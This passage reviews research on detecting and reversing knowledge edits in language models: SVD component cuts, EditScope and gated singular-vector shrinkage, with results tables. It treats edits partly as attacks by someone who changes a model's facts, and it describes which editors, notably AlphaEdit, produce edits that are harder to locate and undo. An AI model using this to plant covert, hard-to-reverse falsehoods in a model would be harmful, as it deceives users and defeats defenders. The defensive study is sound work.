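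Li and colleagues also made pairs of edits in which the second replaced the first edit's object with a third one. With ROME, the second edit reduced the probability of the first edit's object by 97% on GPT-2 XL and 94% on GPT-J. With MEMIT, the reductions were 32% and 89%. MEMIT's weak result on GPT-2 XL is consistent with an editor that only partly reaches its targets, although its edits to that model often failed in the first place.

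*Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) later included distortion and both rates in its comparison of editing methods on GPT-J. Anyone who stored the two updates could subtract them and get the original distribution back, so Li and colleagues' description of the damage as possibly irreversible is too strong. They measured the damage that remains after a second edit changes the fact back.

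The remedy they propose, shown in the table's last row, is to write three correct answers at once instead of one. This reduces the distortion on the hard set from 13.50 to 2.72, but success falls to 80.34%, and the repairer must know other correct answers besides the one the edit replaced. It also doesn't restore the original probabilities. An ignore rate of 3.84% means that about 96% of the other correct answers were at least as probable as before the first edit, and most were probably more so.

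## Removing an edit when only the edited weights remain

To edit a fact back, a repairer has to know which fact changed. Someone who has only the edited model may not know even that, and has to start from the equation

$$W' = W + N$$

knowing W' but neither the original matrix W nor the update N. Any matrix could be N, so this equation has infinitely many solutions.

Knowing the editing method is of limited help in recovering the original weights W. A ROME update has rank one, but subtracting any rank-one matrix from the edited weights W' gives a possible W, and the equation provides no basis for choosing among them.

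Several edited copies of the same original would provide more information, because subtracting one copy from another cancels the original weights W and leaves only the difference between the two updates. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) reconstructs a model's earlier weights from several LoRA fine-tunes of it. For one version of the language model Mistral, it took eight fine-tunes to get a reconstruction that behaved like the original. With a single copy, recovery requires an assumption about how an edit differs from the weights around it.

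### Singular components

The assumption that researchers have tested most is that the edit is unusually large. Singular value decomposition gives this a precise meaning. It writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W' = \sigma_1 a_1 b_1^\top + \sigma_2 a_2 b_2^\top + \dots$$

The columns $a_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the rows $b_i^\top$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and ordered from largest to smallest. Component $i$ takes the dot product of the input with $b_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$, and outputs that multiple of $a_i$. An edited matrix has 1,600 components in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J and Llama 3.

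If the edit dominates the first c components, a repairer can remove it by leaving them out:

$$W_{\text{cut}} = \sum_{i > c} \sigma_i a_i b_i^\top$$

Youssef and colleagues call this a bottom-rank approximation. It needs no training, no prompts and no information about the edit.

A small example shows when removing the edit works. Let the original matrix be W = diag(3, 1), which multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 1. An edit of size s adds s to the second diagonal entry, so W' = diag(3, 1 + s).

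At s = 10, the edited matrix is diag(3, 11). Cutting its largest component, the 11, leaves diag(3, 0). This removes both the edit and the original 1 in that position. The distance from the original matrix still falls from 10 to 1.

At s = 1, the edited matrix is diag(3, 2). Its largest component is now the 3, which belongs to the original matrix. Removing that component leaves diag(0, 2), which still contains the edit but has lost the original's largest component. The distance from the original rises from 1 to about 3.2.

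The changeover is at s = 2, where the matrix is diag(3, 3) and has no unique largest component. Near that point, tiny changes to the matrix can greatly change what a cut removes. If the off-diagonal entries were 0.01 instead of 0, the top component would point halfway between the two directions, and cutting it would remove half of each. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) gives a similar two-by-two example, in which an arbitrarily small change turns a matrix's leading direction by 45 degrees.

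### How large the edit has to be

The general condition comes from a 1972 theorem by Wedin, which people mostly use to work out how much noise can disturb the main components of a matrix. Here, we treat the edit as the signal and the whole original matrix as the noise.

Write a rank-one edit as $N = s\,a b^\top$, where a and b have length 1, and let $\sigma_1(W)$ be the largest singular value of the original matrix. Let θ be the angle between the edit's direction and that of the top component of W', taking the worse of the two angles for columns and rows. If s is larger than $\sigma_1(W)$, the proof in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* gives

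$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\max(\|W^\top a\|,\ \|Wb\|)}{s - \sigma_1(W)}$$

The edit has to be stronger than the original matrix's effect in any direction. The more it exceeds this level, the more closely the top component matches the edit. The match also improves if the original matrix has little effect in the edit's own directions, because the numerator of the bound is then small. In the example with s = 10, the bound on sin θ is 1/(10 − 3), or about 0.14. The true angle is zero because the edit lines up exactly with one of the original components.

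The same theorem covers small edits if we swap the roles of W and N. When s is well below the gap between W's first and second singular values (2 in the example), the top component of W' is close to the top component of W, so cutting it removes original content.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An edit of size 2.5 gives diag(3, 3.5), so the edit's direction has the largest singular value even though 2.5 is less than 3. *Analysis of singular subspaces under random perturbations* (2024) points out that Wedin's bound can become loose or even vacuous when the noise is random. A trained weight matrix isn't random noise, but an edit that fails the condition may still be removable.

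An edit is harder to isolate when its singular value falls in the middle of the order. The bounds for individual singular vectors in *Rate-Optimal Perturbation Bounds for Singular Subspaces with Applications to High-Dimensional Statistics* (2016) require a clear gap both above and below the corresponding singular value. In a matrix with thousands of singular values, many probably lie close together, and the singular vectors of an edit of similar size would mix with those of its neighbours.

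### Where ROME edits end up

Youssef and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (ICLR 2026). They made ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations and compared the known update with each component of the edited matrix. They measured the highest cosine similarity between the rows of the two matrices, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

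On GPT-2 XL, the average similarity was 0.98 with the first component and at most 0.11 with any later one. On GPT-J, it was 0.77 with the first component and 0.45 with the second. On Llama 3 (8 billion weights), it was 0.20, 0.37, 0.25 and 0.29 with the first four components, respectively. Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) showed the same pattern as GPT-J, with lower values.

The standard deviations for Llama 3 are about as large as the averages, so the edit probably sits mainly in the second component for some facts and in the first or fourth for others. Because the components are at right angles, their squared similarities to the edit can be added. Allowing for the variation, the first 15 components contain nearly all of the edit's direction in GPT-2 XL, about 91% in GPT-J and about 78% in Llama 3.

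The measure compares rows, which in Youssef and colleagues' notation have as many numbers as the matrix's output. It therefore covers only the output side of each component. A similarity of 0.98 means that the top component changes outputs in nearly the same direction as the edit, but it doesn't establish that the same inputs activate both.

### Cutting components after a ROME edit

The main experiment used 310 single ROME edits, ten from each of 31 relations. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 components and compared the resulting model's next token with the original model's. The table gives reversal accuracy, which should be high, followed by editing accuracy, which should be low, both in percent.

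| Components cut | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 0.6 / 100 |
| 1 | 87.1 / 7.4 | 32.3 / 60.6 | 5.5 / 95.5 | 31.9 / 62.9 |
| 2 | 88.4 / 4.8 | 72.9 / 6.8 | 28.4 / 66.5 | 51.9 / 42.6 |
| 5 | 91.3 / 1.9 | 77.4 / 3.2 | 66.8 / 20.3 | 56.8 / 34.2 |
| 10 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 78.1 / 2.6 | 76.8 / 9.0 | 62.9 / 27.4 |
| 15 | 93.9 / 1.0 | 78.7 / 2.3 | 80.0 / 6.5 | 62.6 / 24.5 |

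These results fit the similarities well. One cut is nearly enough on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J needs two, and Llama 3 improves gradually over the whole range. The best reversal accuracies were 94.5% on GPT-2 XL (11 cuts), 80.0% on GPT-J (14), 80.0% on Llama 3 (15) and 62.9% on Qwen2.5 (10). Youssef and colleagues chose the best number of cuts using the same 310 edits on which they measured accuracy. This inflates the figures, but the effect must be small because the curves are flat near the top. Llama 3 did best at 15 cuts, the largest number tested, so its accuracy might have risen further with more.

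The corrected formula r-ROME gave almost the same results, with best values of 94.5%, 78.7%, 79.7% and 62.9%. The similarity matters because ROME's original code sometimes produces enormous updates, which would be the easiest to find. On a second dataset that Youssef and colleagues built from the knowledge base YAGO, the best values were 97% on GPT-2 XL, 84% on GPT-J and 73% on Llama 3.

The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the edited facts, also fell sharply after 15 cuts:

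| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 6.04 | 11.57 | 10.07 | 8.99 |
| After 15 cuts | 0.009 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 1.53 |

On GPT-2 XL, the repaired model's whole next-token distribution is almost the same as the original model's. On Llama 3, the standard deviation after the cut is 1.8, three times the average, so most repairs are probably close to the original and a few are far off.

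To test whether the cuts harm the model's general abilities, Youssef and colleagues ran Llama 3 on six language benchmarks, including grammar judgements, film-review sentiment and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. After 15 cuts, the repaired models scored about the same as the edited models, and their scores varied less. Because the study compared them with the edited models and not the original, it can't detect damage that the edit caused and the cuts left in place. Broad benchmarks are also insensitive to changes in single facts. The published results include no neighbourhood score, so we don't know whether the model still says that Léon Blum spoke French after someone removes an edit to Danielle Darrieux.

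Another of their experiments gives indirect evidence on side effects. They had 16 versions of the model, with the first 0 to 15 components removed, continue 100 passages of Wikipedia text. With an unedited GPT-J matrix, the 16 versions produced an average of only 1.37 different five-token continuations per passage. Removing the first 15 components of an unedited matrix therefore has little effect on ordinary text, at least over five tokens.

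### Other editing methods

For MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, which change several matrices, Youssef and colleagues cut the same number of components from all of them at once. They also tested models with 1,000 edits, made either in one batch or in ten successive batches of 100. Each cell gives the best reversal accuracy, with the number of components cut from each matrix in brackets.

| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 in one batch | 1,000 in sequence |
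|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 74% (1) | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (1) | – | – |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 81% (475) | 81% (550) | 81% (465) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (2,162) | 63% (1,065) | 62% (1,165) |

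MEND's edits are almost entirely in the top component. Removing it eliminated practically all of them, but removing more components was harmful. On GPT-J, also removing the second component lowered reversal accuracy from 71% to 11%, and accuracy had recovered to only 55% after 15 components were removed. MEND usually edits the last few layers, where the model probably needs the second component to predict the next token.

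At the other extreme, removing 2,162 components takes out more than half of each Llama 3 matrix. That is closer to switching off much of the MLP block in five layers than to a targeted removal, yet 64% of the next tokens still come out right. The benchmark checks cover only 15-component cuts after ROME edits, so they don't show how much damage the larger cut does. A helpful control would be to make the same cut in the unedited model and count how many of its answers change.

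Editing a batch of 1,000 facts can also produce an update of rank 1,000, and cutting 105 components can't remove all of it. The 59% on GPT-J suggests removing the largest part of each edit is often enough to change the answer back.

### Why null-space projection gets in the way

Youssef and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are hard to cut out because the method projects them onto the null space of preserved knowledge, which makes them less prominent in the top components. The algebra supports part of this explanation. The projection makes the rows of N nearly orthogonal to the main directions of ordinary keys. If the largest components of the original matrix respond mostly to those directions, the edit can't merge with them and forms separate components, whose rank depends on the edit's size. With diag(3, 1) and s = 1, for example, a cut reaches the edit only after removing everything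 larger.

But the projection by itself doesn't make an edit small. In the 2 × 2 example of AlphaEdit, it raised the norm of the update from 2.2 to 2.8. The method's penalty on large updates and its splitting of the edit across several layers may matter just as much. On GPT-2 XL, the only model in the table for which both methods were tested under the same conditions, undoing MEMIT's edits required removing more components than undoing AlphaEdit's (750 against 465).

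*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* offers a fairer comparison because it removes a fixed number of top components instead of choosing the best number afterwards. The paper uses this full removal as the target for a method that shrinks only parts of those components. Each model had 100 CounterFact edits, and the test prompts were paraphrases. The table gives the share of next tokens that matched the original model's after the full removal.

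| | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95% | 84% | 79% |
| MEMIT | 83% | 63% | 61% |
| AlphaEdit | 83% | 55% | 51% |

The ROME results for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 agree closely with those of Youssef and colleagues, although each matrix now held 100 edits and many more components were removed (256 in GPT-2 XL). AlphaEdit is harder to reverse than MEMIT on the two larger models, by 8 and 10 points. This fits the null-space explanation, but recovery drops more from ROME to MEMIT, and MEMIT has no projection.

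Between 21% and 47% of the answers already matched the original model's before the cut, since paraphrased prompts often don't trigger an edit.

### Inferring the new object from the weights

A cut removes an edit without identifying it. Youssef and colleagues also developed a method, EditScope, that works out the new object o' from the edited matrix. It trains the rest of the model to decode the matrix, as follows:

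1. Make many edits with known new objects, and keep the edited matrix from each.
2. Add five made-up tokens with random vectors to the vocabulary. They stand in for the prompt, which the defender doesn't know, and they never change.
3. Put one of the edited matrices into the model, feed in the five tokens, and compare the output with that edit's new object.
4. Adjust the other weights in one layer to make the new object more likely, leaving the edited matrix alone, and repeat with the next matrix.

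Training used 600 matrices from 20 relations. Given new ROME-edited matrices from the same relations, the trained model named the new object in 99% of cases on GPT-2 XL, 98% on GPT-J, 96% on Llama 3 and 91% on Qwen2.5. On 11 relations absent from training, accuracy was still between 87% and nearly 100%. Youssef and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because an edited model gives the new object an excessively high probability. AlphaEdit avoids such high probabilities, and EditScope failed on its edits, with accuracies of 2% and 3%. EditScope reached 99% on MEND edits, and on MEMIT edits it reached 91% with Qwen2.5 and 66% with Mistral.

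The relation can sometimes be identified too. A simple classifier choosing among 30 relations was right 65% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 27% on Llama 3, compared with about 4% for guessing. With the object and a short list of relations, a defender has far fewer possible facts to check. An inverse edit would still require the subject and the original object, which neither method supplies.

EditScope's training data weakens the claim that it needs only the edited weights. All 600 training matrices are edits of the same original matrix, and comparing that many copies should reveal the original, as described earlier. A defender with one suspect model would have to create the training matrices by editing that model, so they would all contain the unknown edit too, and the reported accuracies don't apply to that case.

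### Removing an edit is easier than restoring the answer

After 15 cuts, Llama 3 gave the edited answer in 6.5% of cases and the original answer in 80%. In most of the rest, it gave a third answer. For example, the original model continued "Doug Paisley, who holds a citizenship from" with "Canada", the edit changed this to "Belgium", and after the cuts the model answered "the United States". By contrast, a quarter of the edits to Qwen2.5 survived. For example, it still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series after 13 cuts.

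Third answers are to be expected even from a perfect cut. Suppose the top component's row direction is exactly the edit's direction b. Cutting it then leaves

$$W_{\text{cut}} = W - (Wb)\,b^\top$$

The edit is completely gone, whatever its size, but so is everything the original matrix did with inputs along b, which is the missing 1 in the example with s = 10. ROME's exact constraint had already removed Wb from the edited matrix, so removing components can't restore it.

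If the original answer returns anyway, the information must come from elsewhere, such as other layers or the parts of the matrix that the edit did not change. *One Mask to Rule Them All* argues from different evidence that edits suppress the old fact rather than overwrite it.

Restoring the original answer is also a stricter goal than removing the edit, because it requires one particular token to rank first. The edit counts as removed if any of tens of thousands of other tokens outranks the new object.

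In many of the published examples, though, that token doesn't convey a fact. GPT-J continued "The founder of Tune Hotels is" with "a man who has been" both before the edit and after the repair. In GPT-2 XL's output, the writer Concha Espina passed away at "the age of 84" before an AlphaEdit edit moved her death to Melbourne, and at "the age of 87" after the repair. Both repairs count as successes. Such prompts only require the model to return to a stock phrase, so reversal accuracy overstates how often the original fact comes back. Youssef and colleagues don't report how many of the original outputs named the true object.

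### Choosing the cut without the original model

The best number of components to remove in these experiments was chosen by comparison with the original model, which the defender doesn't have. This hardly matters for a ROME edit, because removing 15 components came within about 1.3 points of the best result on all four models. For MEND, removing 15 would be much worse than removing one, and for AlphaEdit, 15 would be far too few.

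The defender also has to find the edited matrix. ROME leaves an obvious trace in the GPT models but not in Llama 3. In the GPT models, over 80% of the rows of ROME's update point the same way, which makes the matrix's rows more similar to one another. In GPT-2 XL, the average similarity between rows rose from 0.0001 to between 0.006 and 0.018, depending on the relation.

A more general test is to remove components from each layer in turn and count the different continuations the model gives for ordinary text. On the Wikipedia passages, removing components from the edited GPT-J matrix produced an average of 2.46 different continuations, compared with 1.37 for the unedited matrix. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 (1.84 against 1.36), so a single suspect matrix might be hard to classify in that model.

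Once the defender has found the matrix and suspects a particular fact, a reasonable rule is to remove one component at a time until the suspicious answer disappears. This would take one removal for most MEND edits and several for a typical ROME edit to Llama 3. The defender could use perplexity on ordinary text to limit the number of removals, since a sharp rise would mean that the removals have begun to damage the model. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule. With it, the defender could confirm that the edited answer was gone, but not that the new answer was the original one.

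With ROME, a defender who suspects a particular subject could skip the decomposition. The edit's row direction is $u = C^{-1}k$, and both k and C depend only on layers that the edit didn't change. The defender can therefore compute u from the edited model, with some variation from the random snippets used to average k, and remove it however small the edit is. This follows from ROME's formula but still needs an experimental test. Removing u would also lose Wb, as a perfect cut does.

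## Removing some edits and keeping others

Suppose a model's owner corrects 99 facts and an attacker then changes one more. Cutting the largest singular components removes the corrections along with the attack, because the cut isn't specific to any one edit. After 100 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the full cut that restored 95% of the original answers left only 21% of the edited model's answers unchanged.

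Selective reversal tries to undo chosen edits and keep the rest. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues give it two goals. The repaired model should behave like the original model on the facts selected for reversal, and like the edited model on the remaining edited facts. They measure both goals with KL divergence and with agreement, the share of prompts on which two models choose the same next token. Neither score covers unedited facts.

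### Finding the edited facts

The method needs the subject and relation of every edit it is to reverse, but not the original object or the exact edit prompt. Jiang and colleagues assume that a detector has already supplied this list. One candidate is the classifier from *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which predicts whether a model's answer about a given fact comes from pretraining or from an edit. It uses the last layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. ROME edits, and to a lesser extent MEMIT edits, make the hidden states of edited facts easier to distinguish from those of other facts, but MEND edits don't.

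This detector needs a pool of candidate facts to check and known examples of edited and unedited facts to learn from. A defender who knows none of the edits can make some in a related model built on the same base and train the detector there. The experiments excluded edits that failed on a paraphrased prompt, including 583 of the 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, so they did not test the detector on the weakest edits.

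Even with a perfect detector, someone would still have to decide which edits are unwanted. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that detection errors could carry over into the repair, but they don't test this. A missed edit would stay in the model. A false alarm could be worse, because the method would then change an answer that needed no repair.

### Gates on the singular vectors

The method decomposes the edited matrix into its singular components $\sigma_i a_i b_i^\top$. It separates out the r largest, whose sum we call $W_{\text{dom}}$, and leaves the rest, $W_{\text{res}}$, unchanged. Jiang and colleagues set r to 256 in GPT-2 XL and 512 in the larger models.

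Each entry of each vector $a_i$ and $b_i$ in the dominant part then gets its own gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies it. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are the gates for component i, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, the repaired matrix is

$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + \sum_{i \le r} \sigma_i\, \tilde a_i \tilde b_i^\top, \qquad \tilde a_i = \frac{g_i \odot a_i}{\|g_i \odot a_i\|}, \quad \tilde b_i = \frac{h_i \odot b_i}{\|h_i \odot b_i\|}$$

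The divisions, called renormalisation, restore each vector to length 1 after the gates have shrunk it. For GPT-2 XL, there are 256 × 8,000 gates, or about two million.

Gates can remove one fact from a component while keeping another. Suppose a component outputs the dot product of its input with 10 × (0.6, 0.8). It outputs 6 for a fact with the key (1, 0) and 8 for a fact with the key (0, 1). Cutting the component removes both outputs. Closing only the gate on the first entry leaves 10 × (0, 0.8), so the first fact's output drops to 0 and the second's stays at 8. Renormalisation then rescales (0, 0.8) to (0, 1), which raises the second fact's output to 10.

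This works cleanly because the two keys have no nonzero entries in the same position. If the second key were (0.6, 0.8), its output would fall from 10 to 8 even with renormalisation. Real keys will probably overlap too. *EvoEdit* (2025), which presents a method for long sequences of edits, notes that the keys of stored facts are rarely orthonormal, meaning at right angles to one another and of length 1.

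Renormalisation also means that the method can turn a component away from a key but can't delete the component. A component with the row (1, 0) wouldn't change, whatever the values of its gates. This matters less in a real matrix, where a row has thousands of entries to turn towards. All the gates begin at 0.9, which would shrink every component to 81% of its size, but renormalisation restores the original size, so training begins from exactly the edited model.

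### Training without the original model

The original model isn't available as a target for the gates, so Jiang and colleagues use the edited model with $W_{\text{dom}}$ removed completely as the reference model. Selective reversal is meant to improve on this global removal, but here the reference model only has to supply answers for the selected facts.

Training adjusts the gates to minimise $\lambda_{\text{ref}} L_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}}$. The first loss is the KL divergence of the repaired model's next-token distribution from the reference model's, averaged over one paraphrased prompt for each selected fact. The second is an intervention penalty:

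$$L_{\text{int}} = \text{average of } \|(W_{\text{dom}} - \tilde W_{\text{dom}})\,k_j\|^2$$

Here $\tilde W_{\text{dom}}$ is the dominant part after gating, and $k_j$ is the input to the matrix at token j. The average covers every token of the prompts except the last token of the subject. ROME and related methods write their edits at that token, so the penalty pushes the repair to act only there. During training, the method also adds a little random noise to the subject's key to make the repair less dependent on one wording.

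When reversing 50 facts, Jiang and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{ref}}$ to 10 and $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ to 100 for CounterFact and 10,000 for zsRE. A defender doesn't know the remaining edits, so has no direct way to check which setting protects them.

For edits that cover several layers, the method trains the gates one layer at a time, from the highest layer to the lowest, and writes each repaired matrix back before moving on. It therefore fits a high layer's gates to keys computed while the layers below still contain their edits, and those keys change when it repairs the lower layers. This may be one reason for the weaker results on multi-layer edits, though nobody has compared this order with going from lowest to highest.

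### Fifty edits out of a hundred

In the main test, each model received 100 edits, and the method reversed 50 of them at once. Jiang and colleagues compared the method with a baseline called Re-edit, which uses AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back. Re-edit targets the reference model's next-token distribution, so it doesn't require the original objects, unlike an ordinary inverse edit.

Re-edit lacks one of AlphaEdit's usual safeguards, the penalty on changes at the keys of earlier edits, because the repairer doesn't have those keys.

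Each cell below gives agreement with the original model on the reversed facts, then agreement with the edited model on the remaining ones, both in percent.

| Method and model | CounterFact, gates | CounterFact, Re-edit | zsRE, gates | zsRE, Re-edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 96 / 74 | 85 / 85 | 97 / 77 | 99 / 47 |
| ROME, Mistral 7B | 84 / 90 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 93 | 97 / 77 |
| ROME, Llama 3 8B | 76 / 84 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 87 | 61 / 86 |
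| MEMIT, GPT-J | 40 / 58 | 41 / 94 | 98 / 69 | 100 / 79 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 62 / 70 | 65 / 84 | 97 / 85 | 98 / 56 |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 59 / 55 | 59 / 77 | 47 / 49 | 38 / 47 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 50 / 57 | 51 / 79 | 41 / 49 | 40 / 46 |

On CounterFact, the gates reverse slightly more ROME edits than Re-edit on two of the three models, but Re-edit keeps more of the remaining edits in every comparison. With MEMIT on Llama 3, both methods score 59% on the facts to be reversed, but Re-edit keeps 77% of the other answers and the gates keep 55%. Removing all the dominant components still leaves 24% of those other answers unchanged. Relative to that baseline, the gates preserve only about two-fifths of the answers that full removal would change.

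On zsRE, the gates usually keep more, sometimes far more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because subjects repeat, which is consistent with facts about the same subject having nearly identical keys.

Each figure is the average of two runs with 50 reversed facts each. The 74% in the first row averages runs of 70% and 78%, and Re-edit's 47% on zsRE averages runs of 34% and 60%, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

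Using AlphaEdit for the baseline made a large difference. When Jiang and colleagues reran the original editor instead, agreement on the reversed facts fell from 59% to 10% for MEMIT on Llama 3 with CounterFact. For ROME on the same model with zsRE, agreement on the remaining facts fell from 86% to 25%. Inverse edits with the original editor can work well one at a time but do serious damage when made in bulk.

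### One edit, and a thousand

Reversing one edit out of 100 is easier for both methods and suits Re-edit best. On GPT-J and Llama 2 (7 billion weights), Re-edit kept more of the other 99 edits than the gates did in all 16 combinations of model, dataset and editing method. With ROME on GPT-J and CounterFact, Re-edit kept 99% of the other edits and the gates kept 93%, but the gates restored slightly more of the selected answers (81% against 77%).

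The gates didn't always work better when there were fewer edits to reverse. SimIE, one of the editors in the study, adjusts ROME's updates so that a sequence of edits behaves more like a batch. After SimIE edits to GPT-J on CounterFact, reversing 50 facts at once kept 85% of the remaining answers, while reversing one fact kept only 75%.

Jiang and colleagues also reversed 50 edits in models with 1,000 edits. On GPT-2 XL edited with SimIE on CounterFact, the gates restored 92% of the original answers but kept only 36% of the other 950 edits, so about 610 answers changed that should have stayed the same. Re-edit restored 78% and kept 75%. AlphaEdit's edits to the same model were easier to reverse selectively. The gates restored 80% and kept 76%, while Re-edit restored 79% and kept 89%.

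Neither method worked for MEMIT edits on Llama 3. On CounterFact, Re-edit restored none of the selected answers and kept all the others, while the gates restored 30% and kept 28%. The edited model was probably broken before the repair began. Its KL divergence from the original on the selected facts was 17.0, compared with 3.8 after 100 edits, and it no longer gave the original answer to any of them. Keeping the other answers in such a model may be of little use.

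### Prompts outside the training set

The agreement figures for reversed facts were measured on the same paraphrased prompts used to train the gates. A high score could therefore mean that the gates had learned to reverse the edit for one wording but not others. To check this, Jiang and colleagues tested the ROME-edited models on the original edit prompts, which the training hadn't used.

| | GPT-2 XL | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
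|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, before reversal | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| CounterFact, after reversal | 59% | 49% | 46% |
| zsRE, before reversal | 0% | 20% | 3% |
| zsRE, after reversal | 71% | 80% | 56% |

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method reverses the edited fact and doesn't merely fit the paraphrase. The gains are too large to come only from fitting one wording. But on CounterFact, the model still fails to give the original answer to between 41% and 54% of the prompts used to make the edits. The published scores don't show how often the model gives the edited answer in those cases and how often it gives a third one.

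Most of this gap doesn't come from the reference model. In GPT-2 XL with 1,000 SimIE edits, the reference model gave the original answer on 92% of the original CounterFact prompts, while the gates, which were trained to imitate it on paraphrases, did so on 62%. On the paraphrases, the reference model scored 94% and the gates 92%.

Training also uses only the next token, although many objects are longer than one token. Jiang and colleagues defend this with a test in which they forced the edited model to begin with the original model's first token, then compared up to ten tokens of output. Between 37% and 57% of the later tokens matched. This shows that the first token has some influence, but about half of the later tokens still differed.

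A Llama 3 model with MEMIT edits scored about the same on six broad language benchmarks before and after selective reversal. These benchmarks are too coarse to detect changes to single facts.

### Whether edits are sparse and separable

Jiang and colleagues infer that each edit occupies only a few entries of the dominant singular vectors, and that a moderate number of edits won't overlap much there. They took the idea partly from AdaEdit, an editing method that still works well when it keeps only the largest entries of an update's dominant singular vectors. That result supports the claim that each edit occupies few entries, but it doesn't show that different edits occupy different ones.

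Their main argument is that the gates preserve many of the remaining edits even though those edits aren't used in training. The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that this selectivity comes from the intervention penalty rather than the gates themselves. The penalty discourages changes that affect ordinary tokens, much as ROME and AlphaEdit limit the side effects of an edit. Without it, agreement on the remaining ROME edits to GPT-2 XL fell from 74% to 23% on CounterFact and from 77% to 6% on zsRE, close to the full cut's 21% and 4%. Removing renormalisation had a smaller effect, lowering the scores to 61% and 68%.

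The ease of fitting the gates also proves little, because there are two million gates and only 50 prompts to fit them to. When Jiang and colleagues gated only the input side of each component in Llama 3, rather than both sides, reversal fell only from 76% to 74% on the CounterFact paraphrases, but from 46% to 12% on the original edit prompts. Gates can evidently produce the right answers in training without locating the edit.

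The method also has enough components for 100 edits to separate without sharing any. A hundred ROME updates have a combined rank of at most 100, and the method uses 256 components in GPT-2 XL. Singular value decomposition usually mixes overlapping updates, so each edit probably doesn't get its own component, but the experiments can't rule out that much of the separation is between components rather than within them. Testing the method with a single gate per component would check this. It would also help to know how many gates close for each edit and whether different edits close the same ones, but Jiang and colleagues don't report this.

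MEMIT edits to GPT-J can be separated, although Jiang and colleagues attribute the gates' weaker results with MEMIT and AlphaEdit on that model to edits that are entangled across layers. When they reversed single MEMIT edits on zsRE, Re-edit restored all the selected answers and kept 99% of the others, while the gates restored 98% and kept 83%. Re-edit separates facts by their keys, which doesn't require an edit to be sparse in any singular vector.

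More edits do not always make it harder to remove some and keep others. For SimIE on GPT-2 XL, going from 100 edits to 1,000 reduced agreement on the remaining CounterFact edits from 73% to 36%. On zsRE, agreement fell only from 77% to 73%, and for AlphaEdit on zsRE it rose from 77% to 81%. If separation is limited to a "moderate" number of edits, that number depends on the editor and the facts.

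Some of the failures occurred because the gates were imitating a poor reference model, not because the edits were hard to separate. For AlphaEdit on Llama 3 and CounterFact, the reference model gave the original next token for only 51 of the 100 facts, and the gates reached 50%. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the edited model already matched the original on 35% of the paraphrases, and the reference model and the gates both matched it on 40%. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to the same model, Youssef and colleagues got 59% by cutting only 105 components per matrix instead of 512. They used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A smaller cut might still have made a better reference model, though a defender couldn't easily check this without the original model.

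## Whether the original fact survives the edit

Every repair that works without the original weights assumes that the edited model still contains the original fact. On one account, a successful edit overwrites the fact, so there is nothing to recover. On the other, the edit adds a stronger signal that keeps the model from retrieving the fact, and weakening that signal can bring the old answer back.

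### Overwriting and suppression

A ROME edit removes the old value from the edited matrix, but the original fact may survive elsewhere in the model. A language model adds up the outputs of all its layers before it chooses a token, and other layers may still make the old answer more likely.

Suppose the edited layer originally gave "French" 2 points, while the other layers gave "French" 3 points and "English" 1. The edit changes that layer's contribution to 0 points for "French" and 9 for "English", so "English" wins by 10 to 3. If a repairer switches the layer off, "French" wins by 3 to 1, even though the old value in the edited matrix is still lost. If all 5 points for "French" had come from the edited layer, switching it off would leave "English" ahead by 1 to 0.

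The two accounts therefore predict different results for a repair that cancels the new object without using information about the old one. If the fact is gone, nothing in the model favours French over English for Danielle Darrieux in particular. The repaired model should rank the original object above the new one about half the time, or somewhat more often if the original is the more common answer. If the fact survives, the original object should rank higher about as often as in the unedited model, which is about 78% of the time for GPT-2 XL. The model's top choice of token should also return to what it was before the edit, even for facts not used to build the repair.

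### Editing away from the fact's apparent location

ROME's developers used causal tracing to help choose which layer to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether edits work best at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They tested edits at nine different layers, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

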